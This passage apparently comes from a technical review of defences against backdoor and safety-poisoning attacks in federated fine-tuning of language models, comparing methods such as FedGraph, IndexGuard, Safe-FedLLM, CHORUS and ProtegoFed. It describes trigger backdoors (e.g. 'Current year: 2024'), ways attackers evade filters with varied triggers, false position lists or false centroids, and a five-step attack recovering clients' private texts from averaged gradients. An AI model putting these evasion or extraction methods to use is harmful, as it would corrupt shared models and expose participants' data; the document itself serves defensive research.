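Only the second example fits the assumption about honest clients. There, the attackers are all linked to each other and the honest clients have no links. In the first example, the honest clients agree as widely among themselves as the attackers do. FedGraph separates the groups in both cases because its last step doesn't penalise agreement, but keeps the majority whose members have similar positions in the network, even if they are similar only in having no links.

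Against the insulting backdoors in the table above, FedGraph removed an average of 95.5% of the malicious updates and 2.33% of the honest ones, and the attack success rate fell to zero. Those averages come from one model and one type of attack, with 40% of clients malicious. When the backdoors made the same model refuse requests, two of the five still succeeded 15% and 18% of the time, although the abstract states that rates are consistently below 10%.

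Detection was weakest with the most uneven mix of texts, though it was not best with an even one.

| α | Malicious updates removed, average | Honest updates removed, average | Malicious updates removed, "Current year: 2024" | Honest updates removed, "Current year: 2024" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85.25% | 5.00% | 56.25% | 15.00% |
| 0.5 | 93.55% | 2.83% | 90.00% | 4.17% |
| 10 | 98.25% | 1.00% | 96.25% | 2.50% |
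| 100 | 98.25% | 0.67% | 100.00% | 0.00% |
| IID | 91.75% | 3.00% | 95.00% | 2.50% |

The last two columns show the backdoor with the worst result at α = 0.1, whose trigger is the phrase "Current year: 2024". FedGraph missed an average of 1.75 of the four malicious updates in each round, yet the attack never succeeded. In a separate test with two attackers and no filter, this trigger worked only 2% of the time. A filter can evidently stop a backdoor without catching every malicious update. The server also discarded 15% of the honest clients' updates. If the same client lost its updates in most rounds, the model would have learned little from it, but the paper doesn't report results for individual clients.

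These tests varied text length, but differences in subject could cause a different kind of error. Suppose there are ten clients, four attackers and six honest firms. Three of the honest firms are law firms whose updates resemble each other, while the other three firms' updates resemble no one else's. Each law firm then has two links, each attacker has three, and the other honest firms have none. The law firms' link counts are closer to the attackers' than to those of the other honest firms. The only group with more than half the clients would probably combine the law firms with the attackers, and the server would discard the other three firms' updates.

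FedGraph also needs several attackers to work well. With one malicious client in ten, it removed only 30% to 40% of the malicious updates, because there were no other attackers' updates for them to resemble. A lone attacker did little damage in these tests, however. Three attackers using the 2024 trigger were a bigger problem. FedGraph removed only 17% of their updates, and the attack success rate was 34%, compared with 31% without a filter.

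The lowest local poisoning ratio in the FedGraph experiments was 20%, where detection averaged 86.5%. Clients with 2% or 6% poisoned data would send updates that are much less similar to one another, and FedGraph might not detect them.

### Comparing positions instead of values

IndexGuard, a method from Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris (2026), in *IndexGuard*, also looks for excessive agreement, but the server doesn't see the updates themselves. Each client lists the positions of the *K* numbers that changed most in its LoRA matrices, without revealing the values. If $S_i$ is the list from client *i*, the overlap between two clients is

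$$\text{IOS}_{ij} = \frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{K} .$$

With K = 4, the lists {2, 5, 7, 9} and {2, 5, 8, 9} share three positions, so their overlap is 0.75. The server clusters the clients by overlap and calculates each cluster's cohesion, which is the average overlap between its members. It always keeps the largest cluster. It removes a smaller cluster if its cohesion exceeds the median cohesion of all clusters by at least 0.05, unless the cluster is more than 0.7 times the size of the largest. This size limit protects a large second group of honest clients, such as the law firms in a federation of hospitals.

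These tests are closer to the situation of affected clients than FedGraph's, because each malicious client normally poisoned only 5% of its data. By default, six of 30 clients were malicious. Dogani and colleagues also varied the clients' content by using a Dirichlet distribution to split AG News, a collection of news texts labelled by topic, such as sport or business. Clients therefore had different subjects when α was low. The table gives the share of clients that IndexGuard classified correctly.

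| Trigger | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 99.67% | 100% | 100% |
| Rare word | 97.20% | 98.20% | 99.10% |
| Sentence structure | 98.70% | 99.30% | 99.60% |
| Biblical style | 99.33% | 100% | 100% |

Differences in topic reduced accuracy only slightly. The lowest result, 97.2%, is an average of less than one misclassified client out of 30. But accuracy doesn't distinguish missed attackers from false alarms, and a server that removed no clients would classify 80% of them correctly.

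In one published example with 30 clients, nine of them malicious, the server would keep all nine attackers under the stated rule for removing clusters. From the overlaps given for every pair of clients, the attackers' cohesion works out at 0.331 and the honest clients' at 0.285. With two clusters, the median is the average of these values, 0.308. The attackers' cohesion is only 0.023 above it, and the rule requires a margin of 0.05. The lists clearly contain a signal, because overlaps between attackers and honest clients average only about 0.24. The good results in the table may depend on a margin other than the published one, or the example may be atypical.

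Malicious clients' updates are also less similar when the clients use different triggers. When three malicious clients out of ten each used a different backdoor, they no longer formed one cohesive group for the basic rule to detect, and Dogani and colleagues had to extend the rule. The attack was also weaker, with an average success rate of 33% after ten rounds, compared with nearly 99% after nine rounds when all three used the same backdoor. A contaminated dataset that several honest clients download is closer to the shared backdoor, which is more dangerous but easier for IndexGuard to handle.

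With the filter removing whole clients, final accuracy was 0.651 instead of 0.690 on AG News, and 0.895 instead of 0.921 on a set of film reviews. Dogani and colleagues attribute the loss to the missing clients and their data. If 20% of equally large clients each have 5% poisoned samples, removing those clients eliminates the poisoned samples, which are 1% of all data, but also discards 19% of the clean data. Searching for poisoned samples at those clients could keep most of the clean data.

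### Unsafe data without a trigger

Training data can also make a model unsafe on all inputs, without a trigger. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied malicious clients whose examples answer harmful requests that a safe model would refuse. Training on these examples lowered the model's safety score by up to 70%, and six existing defences raised it by at most four points.

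They attribute the failure to similarities between honest and malicious clients' updates. An honest client trains the model to answer ordinary questions directly and in detail, and a malicious client trains it to answer harmful questions in the same way. In image classification, by contrast, a client that labels cats as dogs produces updates that conflict with those of other clients.

Their repair does not require comparing clients. After combining the updates, the server has a language model write harmful requests with safe answers and ordinary requests with helpful ones. The server then fine-tunes the shared model on these examples for a few steps. The safety score rose by up to 69 points, and in some cases it matched or exceeded that of a model trained without malicious clients.

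The same repair is less promising for backdoors. The server doesn't know the trigger, so its examples wouldn't include the trigger. The model could learn to behave safely on those examples while keeping the backdoor. Dogani and colleagues also note that backdoors can persist through further fine-tuning.

Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, used the same kind of attack and found that a server can recognise the malicious updates if it has examples of them. Before training starts, the server simulates honest and malicious clients and fits a simple classifier, called a probe, to the changes in the first layer's B matrices. The probe scales each set of changes $x$ to length 1 and computes a probability that the update is malicious:

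$$s = \sigma(a^{\top}\tilde x + c), \qquad \tilde x = \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert} ,$$

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the classifier learns $a$ and $c$ from the labelled examples.

This is consistent with what Ye and colleagues found. Two groups of updates can overlap in most directions and still differ in one. A classifier trained on labeled examples can find that difference, but a filter that uses only overall distances would miss it.

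Safe-FedLLM uses the probe in three ways. The step-level version checks a client after every local training step, and the client-level version checks the final update. The shadow-level version has each client train a second set of LoRA matrices that never enters the shared model. If a share *r* of its steps looks malicious, the client's weight is $(1-r)^7$. Two suspicious steps out of ten reduce the weight to 0.21, and five reduce it to 0.008.

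Tao and colleagues tested each version with 20% to 50% malicious clients and four combinations of honest and malicious data.

| Version | Malicious updates detected | Honest updates flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Step-level | 97% to 100% | 5% to 18% |
| Client-level | 100% | 3% to 17% |
| Shadow-level | 99% to 100% | 0% to 0.6% |

The probe checks each client separately, so it doesn't need an honest majority. The shadow-level version worked just as well when half the clients were malicious. It also restored the model's behaviour. In one test with 30% malicious clients, 92% of the model's answers to harmful requests passed a simple safety check, compared with 52% under plain averaging, 60% under a version of Krum that averages several updates, and 53% under FLAME.

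The first two versions become less precise during training, because the shared model changes and honest updates no longer resemble the simulated ones. Tao and colleagues therefore fix each client's weight after 20 of the 100 rounds. A malicious client could exploit this by using clean data until then. The shadow-level version avoids this problem, but a malicious client could presumably train its second set of matrices on clean data.

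Safe-FedLLM is largely untested on clients whose data differ in content. The honest clients used the same two collections of chatbot conversations as the simulation, and Tao and colleagues did not vary how much the clients differed. A probe trained only on updates from such conversations might flag an update from a court's judgments simply because the text is different. The probe also needs a new simulation for every base model, and the clients must start from the same LoRA matrices as in the simulation. The paper compares Safe-FedLLM with plain averaging and seven existing defences but not with Ye and colleagues' repair, so it doesn't show which of the two works better.

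### Testing what an update does

CHORUS, the method from *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, works without a server. Each participant exchanges LoRA matrices with a few neighbours, loads the matrices it receives into the model to test how the model behaves, and averages those it accepts. CHORUS tests behaviour because a clinic's update and a law firm's may look very different, but neither should make the model refuse harmless questions.

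CHORUS targets backdoors that make the model refuse. The receiver shows the model an example in which a question containing an arbitrary word, such as "Placid", gets a refusal, then asks another question with the same word. A backdoored model imitates the refusal more readily than a clean one, even though "Placid" isn't the attacker's trigger. The receiver flags the sender's matrices if the model refuses more than 25% of such questions. All the sender's neighbours then share their scores and decide by majority vote.

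The other test looks for a refusal that the model has memorised. The receiver collects phrases that the suspect model tends to produce, and measures how much more probable each phrase *y* becomes when the prompt contains an example of it:

$$\text{movability} = \log P(y \mid \text{with example}) - \log P(y \mid \text{without example}) ,$$

averaged over the tokens of the phrase and over several prompts. Suppose an example raises the log-probability from −3 to −0.5 in the receiver's own model, a movability of 2.5. A backdoored model already expects the phrase, so it might go from −0.2 to −0.1, a movability of only 0.1. The ratio of 0.04 is strong evidence of memorisation. Neighbours pool the phrases they find, but each does its own measurement, so a dishonest neighbour can add useless phrases but can't decide the result.

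Biswas and colleagues compared CHORUS with AlignIns, which looks for updates whose direction or pattern of positive and negative values is unusual. The test had 16 participants, one of them malicious, and their task mixes differed strongly (α = 0.1). The ranges cover two models and two datasets.

| | No defence | AlignIns | CHORUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious updates rejected | – | 75% to 97% | 100% |
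| Honest updates rejected | – | 34% to 37% | 0.1% to 4.7% |
| Attack success at the attacker's neighbours | 48% to 63% | 0.2% to 23% | 0% to 2.2% |

These are the best results for any filter here on clients whose tasks really differ, but the comparison exaggerates the advantage over AlignIns. Each participant had three neighbours, and this version of AlignIns required it to reject one neighbour's update every round. Even if the attacker's three honest neighbours always rejected the attacker's update, the other 12 participants would each reject an honest one. Those 12 rejections are 29% of the 42 honest updates, so most of AlignIns's false alarms come from this requirement rather than from differences in content.

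On Llama-2-7B-Chat with Alpaca data, the imitation test alone caught 90.3% of malicious updates and the movability test alone caught 91.8%, but together they caught all of them. The imitation test gets weaker as the backdoor becomes established, while the movability test needs a few rounds to collect phrases.

The movability test could fail when the receiver is itself an affected client, because the test uses the receiver's own model as the clean reference. If the receiver has trained on the same contaminated dataset as its neighbour, both models have memorised the refusal. An example then hardly changes the refusal's probability in either model, so CHORUS would discard the refusal as a common expression. The imitation test would still work as long as most of the sender's neighbours vote to reject.

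Training with CHORUS also takes 3.0 to 4.1 times as long as training without a defence. Its tests look for refusals, so detecting a backdoor that adds a link or praises a company would require different tests. A participant that rejects its neighbour's matrices still loses everything the neighbour learned from clean data.

### When plain averaging does better

Filtering may be worse than doing nothing if clients are very different and each can do only limited harm. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) proved this for label poisoning, where some clients have wrong labels on any share of their samples but otherwise follow the training procedure exactly, as affected clients do.

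Their argument depends on two limits. Let $f$ be the average loss of the clean clients and $f_k$ the loss of client *k*. No clean client's gradient may differ from the average by more than ξ, and no poisoned client's by more than $D$:

$$\lVert \nabla f_k - \nabla f \rVert \leq \xi \;\text{ (clean)}, \qquad \lVert \nabla f_k - \nabla f \rVert \leq D \;\text{ (poisoned)} .$$

The first limit measures heterogeneity and the second measures harm. The analysis also assumes that the loss is smooth and that gradients from individual samples don't vary too much.

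If a share δ of the clients is poisoned, the error remaining after long training, measured as the squared gradient of $f$, is at most of the order $\delta^2 D^2$ for plain averaging. For a robust rule it is at most of the order $\kappa^2 \xi^2$, where κ describes how well the rule approximates the average of the clean clients. The bound for robust rules depends on ξ because they treat updates far from the rest as possibly poisoned, including honest ones. Plain averaging keeps all updates, so its bound depends only on the poisoning.

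When each clean client has a kind of data that no other client has, ξ is about as large as $D$. The table below compares the bounds in that case, in units of ξ² and without constant factors. Trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter, and centred clipping limits how much any one update can change the result.

| Share of clients poisoned | Plain average, $\delta^2$ | Trimmed mean, $\delta^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | Centred clipping, $\delta$ |
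|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| 40% | 0.16 | 4.00 | 0.40 |

Peng and colleagues also proved that no method can do better than the order of $\delta^2 \min(D^2, \xi^2)$ unless it knows which clients are poisoned. Plain averaging reaches this limit when clients differ enough.

Their experiments with image classifiers support this only when clients' data differ the most. They used ten clients, one with wrong labels. Plain averaging was the most accurate method when each client had images of a single class. When clients' data differed moderately, some robust rules did as well or better. With IID data and the simplest model, plain averaging was noticeably worse than the other methods.

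The theorem doesn't cover backdoors as such. Like the earlier guarantee for corrupted data sources, it concerns performance on clean data, which a backdoor hardly affects. It also assumes that the attacker changes only labels, whereas a backdoor normally requires changing the inputs too. A malicious client can exceed any limit on harm by scaling up its update.

Plain averaging is the undefended case in the backdoor experiments, where four affected clients out of ten were enough for a backdoor success rate above 60%. The part of the theorem that applies here is that a robust rule can do more damage to ordinary performance than the poison it is meant to stop, particularly if it excludes the only clients in a field. Removing poisoned samples at the clients before training avoids that harm, as long as the search can distinguish poisoned data from rare data.

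## Privacy and dishonest participants

In ProtegoFed, clients remove their own poisoned samples, but each must first send the server an honest centroid. A single centroid probably reveals less about a client's texts than the updates the client sends anyway, but it does show the server which clients have mostly poisoned data. Secure aggregation would hide this, but the server could then no longer cluster the centroids. In the one published test with dishonest clients, false centroids from 40% of the clients hardly affected the search for poisoned samples, but those clients' updates still put a backdoor into the shared model.

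### What the server can learn from a centroid

Zhao and colleagues chose centroids partly for privacy. Attackers can sometimes reconstruct training samples from gradients, whereas a centroid does not correspond to any real sample.

An average over few samples offers less protection. The centroid of a one-sample cluster is that sample's gradient, and with two samples, anyone who knows one gradient can calculate the other. The cosine transform doesn't help, because ProtegoFed keeps every coefficient and the server can reverse the transform. A federation could set a minimum of, say, 50 samples and let smaller clients use the global centroid without contributing to it.

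Ordinary training probably reveals more than a centroid does. If a client took one plain gradient step on its main cluster, the change in its last-layer B matrix would be the average gradient times the learning rate, which contains the same information as the centroid. Real updates also cover the other LoRA matrices, and clients send new ones every round. A centroid therefore adds little information if the server already receives individual updates.

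Reconstructing text from LoRA gradients is also difficult for a server that follows the rules. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026), in *MineGrad*, note that some earlier attacks worked only when there were fewer training tokens than the LoRA rank, so at rank 4 even one short question is too long. Their attack avoids this limit, but the server has to tamper with the pretrained model and the LoRA matrices before sending them out. Clients can make tampering harder by downloading the base model from its publisher and generating matrix A from an agreed random seed.

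An average can be sensitive even if nobody can recover a sample from it. *PROTEAN* (2025), a system for detecting network intrusions, has clients share an average for each type of attack. Its developers tried to reconstruct data from these averages and recovered only a typical profile of each type. For a language-model client, a typical profile might still be informative, because the server could compute gradients for public texts from several fields and see which field's average lies closest to the client's centroid.

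The server can also see which clients have mostly poisoned data, because their centroids lie among the poisoned samples. It can't distinguish a client with 5% poison from one with 40%, since both send clean centroids if they separate their samples correctly. A bank whose data is mostly poisoned may not want a competitor that runs the server to know. A clean client in an unusual field could also come under suspicion.

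### Sending centroids repeatedly

Suppose a client sends the centroid of 200 samples, then adds one sample and sends a new centroid. If the other 200 stay in the cluster, the server can calculate the new sample's feature vector exactly:

$$f_{201} = 201\,c_{\text{new}} - 200\,c_{\text{old}} .$$

Yang, Luo and Li (2025), in *Breaking Privacy in Federated Clustering*, exploited a similar leak in k-means, a clustering method that moves samples between clusters over several rounds. If a cluster's sum falls from 50 to 43 because one sample has left, that sample must be 7. In real runs, many samples move at once, so their attack reconstructs the samples' possible paths through the clusters and solves the resulting equations.

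The attack recovered at least one input exactly in 43% to 48% of runs on small artificial datasets, and in 77% of runs on photographs of faces. It failed in all 526 artificial-data runs that lasted only two rounds. ProtegoFed normally sends one centroid per client, which doesn't provide the sequence this attack needs. Repeating the search every month as clients collect more data would remove that protection.

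### Reading text from averaged updates

In November 2026, Antipov (2026), in *80% чужих текстов удалось прочитать без доступа к оригиналам*, reported that researchers had recovered up to 80.2% of private sentences from federated updates. The research is by Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*. Their attacker is an ordinary client that follows the protocol but analyses the shared model after each round:

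1. It calculates the average gradient $G$ from the change in the shared model, then removes its own gradient. With $c$ clients, the others' average is $(cG - G_{\text{own}})/(c-1)$.
2. It uses the gradient of the input layer to find out which tokens occurred in the other clients' texts.
3. It assembles candidate sentences from those tokens, favouring fluent ones that fit the output layer's gradient.
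4. It checks whether each candidate's own gradient is present in the average.
5. It subtracts the gradients of confirmed sentences, which makes the remaining ones easier to find, and repeats the search.

In one test, four other clients each had 32 sentences from film reviews, each at most 16 tokens long. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences, and repeated subtraction brought the total to 100. Every sentence the attack accepted was correct. With longer texts, precision fell to 80% at 64 tokens and 67% at 96.

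These conditions are very different from those of a ProtegoFed centroid.

| | Text-recovery attack | ProtegoFed centroid |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the information | Any client | The server |
| Whose data it covers | All other clients together | One client |
| Parts of the model | All, including the input and output layers | One LoRA matrix in the last layer |
| Amount of information | About 160 million numbers for the smallest model tested | 16,384 numbers |

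The published attack doesn't apply to centroids, because it relies on gradients from the input layer, the first block and the output layer, and a centroid contains none of these. A federation that exchanges only LoRA matrices doesn't send these gradients either. The attack also works best on models that, unlike Llama, run two parts of each block in parallel. A reduced version recovered seven of 32 sentences from Mistral-7B, which runs those parts one after the other. A centroid does have the disadvantage of isolating a single client's data.

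### Why secure aggregation prevents clustering

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the clients' messages but not the individual messages. As *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) explains, clients add random masks that cancel out in the sum. Here are the five centroids from the earlier example, in which client 5 has mostly poisoned data:

| Client | Centroid | Mask | Server receives |
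|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | −12 | −12 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 10 | −8 | 2 |
| Sum | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The server can calculate the average, 2, but can't tell whether one client has a centroid of 10 or all five have a centroid of 2, so it can't leave out client 5, which ProtegoFed requires it to do. The same problem affects filters that compare updates, including Krum, FLAME and FreqFed.

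Secure aggregation also doesn't stop Shrikanth and colleagues' attack, because a curious client needs only the average.

A federation could use secure aggregation for its training updates and leave only the centroids visible. ProtegoFed would still work, because it needs the individual centroids only once, before training. The centroids would then be the main source of information about individual clients, so a minimum cluster size would matter more.

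### How much noise a centroid can take

Each client could add random noise to its centroid before sending it. To satisfy differential privacy, the noise must ensure that replacing any one sample hardly changes the probability of any message the server might receive.

Suppose clean and poisoned samples are 10 apart, and no two samples are further apart than that. Replacing one sample in a cluster of 100 then moves the centroid by at most 0.1. (This ignores the possibility that the new sample changes the clustering, which a formal guarantee would have to cover.) If each client adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to each of the $d$ numbers in its centroid, two centroids that were a distance $D$ apart will typically end up

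$$\sqrt{D^2 + 2\sigma^2 d}$$

apart. With $d$ = 16,384, even modest noise adds a great deal of distance.

| Samples in each cluster | σ | Two clean centroids | One clean, one poisoned | Chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 18.1 | 20.7 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 90.5 | 91.1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 362.0 | 362.2 | 2 |

With σ = 0.1, the noise is as large as the greatest effect of one sample, and the server can still easily tell the two kinds of centroid apart. With σ = 0.5, the gap between them is about as large as the chance variation. In a cluster of five, one sample can move the centroid by 2, so the same protection as in the second row requires noise of that size. Noise that large hides the gap.

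Shorter centroids would need less total noise. If all clients used the same random projection to reduce their centroids to 64 numbers, the distances for σ = 0.5 would be about 5.7 and 11.5, which the server could easily distinguish. But noise that protects individual samples wouldn't hide a mostly poisoned client, because the server has to recognise such clients for the method to work.

Shrikanth and colleagues also tested noise against their text-recovery attack. Every non-zero level they tried reduced exact recovery from 100 sentences to none, while limiting the size of the gradients made no difference. This result doesn't guarantee privacy against other attacks. *TIGER* (2026) warns that some existing attacks are sensitive to small numerical disturbances, so the risk may be greater than their failure suggests.

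### Checking clients without seeing their updates

IndexGuard avoids the conflict with secure aggregation by splitting each round in two. The server first uses the clients' lists of positions to decide which clients to exclude, and the remaining clients then send their updates through secure aggregation. Dogani and colleagues also propose scrambling the positions with a secret that the clients share. The server can still count the positions two clients have in common, but it can't tell which parameters they refer to. If any client gives the server the secret, all clients lose this protection.

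Malicious clients can send a false list of positions. In one test, they replaced most of the positions typical of a poisoned update with harmless-looking ones. IndexGuard then classified only 71% of clients correctly and ranked them by suspicion barely better than chance. When they replaced only half, it caught every malicious client. Dogani and colleagues see a trade-off for attackers, because the attack success rate without a filter was 55% when most positions were replaced and 82% when half were. However, a false list doesn't change the update itself, so it is unclear why replacing more positions should weaken the attack.

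They suggest that clients prove their lists are correct with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the server check the lists without seeing the update. Their prototype took about four seconds to produce a proof and less than one second to check it, but it had only 32 private inputs, while a LoRA update can have millions of numbers. Even a valid proof wouldn't show that the client's data is clean. Proving that a centroid is correct would be harder, because the proof would have to cover gradients from the whole model.

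Other methods reveal less than individual updates but more than one overall sum. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes PEAR, which compares encrypted updates, and FedGT, which tests clients in groups. A simple version of group testing could place nine clients in a three-by-three grid and give the server only the sum for each row and column. If eight centroids are 0 and one is 10, the server can identify the unusual client from the one row and one column that add up to 10. If there are two such clients in different rows and columns, the server can narrow them down to four positions but can't tell from the sums which two are right.

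*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) evaluates only the combined model, so it works with secure aggregation. Clients test the model on their own data and report their losses, which the server uses to adjust the reputations of clients who took part in the previous round. This seems poorly suited to detecting backdoors, because they hardly affect the loss on clean data. The loss on an affected client's poisoned samples would fall as the model learned the backdoor.

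None of these methods finds individual poisoned samples, but ProtegoFed could adopt IndexGuard's idea of a shared secret. If all clients shuffled their centroids' numbers into the same secret order, the distances between centroids would stay the same, so the server could cluster them as before without knowing which parameter each number belonged to. This variant would need testing, and the server would still see which clients stood out. Computing the global centroid from trusted examples instead would protect privacy better, since clients would send nothing before training.

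### Malicious clients that send false centroids

Zhao and colleagues tested ProtegoFed with up to 40% malicious clients working together. These clients sent the average of their poisoned samples as their centroid and trained on all of those samples. Recall at the honest clients was still at least 99.49%. This is expected from a majority vote, since at least 60% of the centroids were honest.

The shared model was less well protected. When 40% of clients were malicious, the attack success rate was 40.29% with ProtegoFed alone and 0% when the server also used FreqFed to filter updates. The honest clients had removed their own poisoned samples, but ProtegoFed can't force malicious clients to do the same.

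FreqFed also benefits from the earlier cleaning, because malicious updates are easier to recognise once the honest clients have removed their poisoned samples. When 10% of every client's data was poisoned and FreqFed was the only defence, the attack success rate exceeded 90% in 13 of 16 combinations of dataset and trigger. All the updates contained the backdoor, so there was no clean majority for the filter to find.

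However, Zhao and colleagues didn't test malicious clients together with uneven poisoning. In the combined test, the honest clients had similar data and the same poisoning ratio. If ten of 25 clients are malicious and three of the 15 honest ones have mostly poisoned data with the same backdoor, there are 13 poisoned centroids and only 12 clean ones. The global centroid would then probably lie among the poisoned samples, and the honest clients would delete their clean data. Zhao and colleagues also tested only one kind of false centroid.

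Adding FreqFed to ProtegoFed reduces privacy, because the server must see individual updates in every round. IndexGuard might be a better addition where clients insist on secure aggregation, but that combination needs to be tested separately.

Attackers who only supply data can also adapt to the defence. Recall fell to 62% on poisoned samples designed to evade it, though those samples barely worked as an attack.

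A dishonest server could do more damage than any one client because it could send every client a false global centroid. This is another reason for clients to read a few samples from each group before deleting anything.

### Clients that join late

A client that joins during training can use the existing global centroid. Zhao and colleagues report how long this takes but not how many poisoned samples clients that join late find.

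Updating the global centroid with newcomers' centroids, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, gives attackers another chance to corrupt it. If a federation has 15 clean centroids and 10 poisoned ones, six malicious newcomers would give the poisoned ones a majority. The server could keep the original global centroid until someone has checked the newcomers. But if the original clients were all hospitals, that centroid may work poorly for the first law firm to join.

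Updates to the global centroid can also reveal a newcomer's centroid to the other clients. Suppose one number in the global centroid is 3.0 when the main group has 20 clients and 3.1 after one more joins. Any client that knows both values and the size of the group can calculate the newcomer's value as 21 × 3.1 − 20 × 3.0 = 5.1. If the server waits until several clients have joined before sending out a new global centroid, the others can calculate only the newcomers' average.
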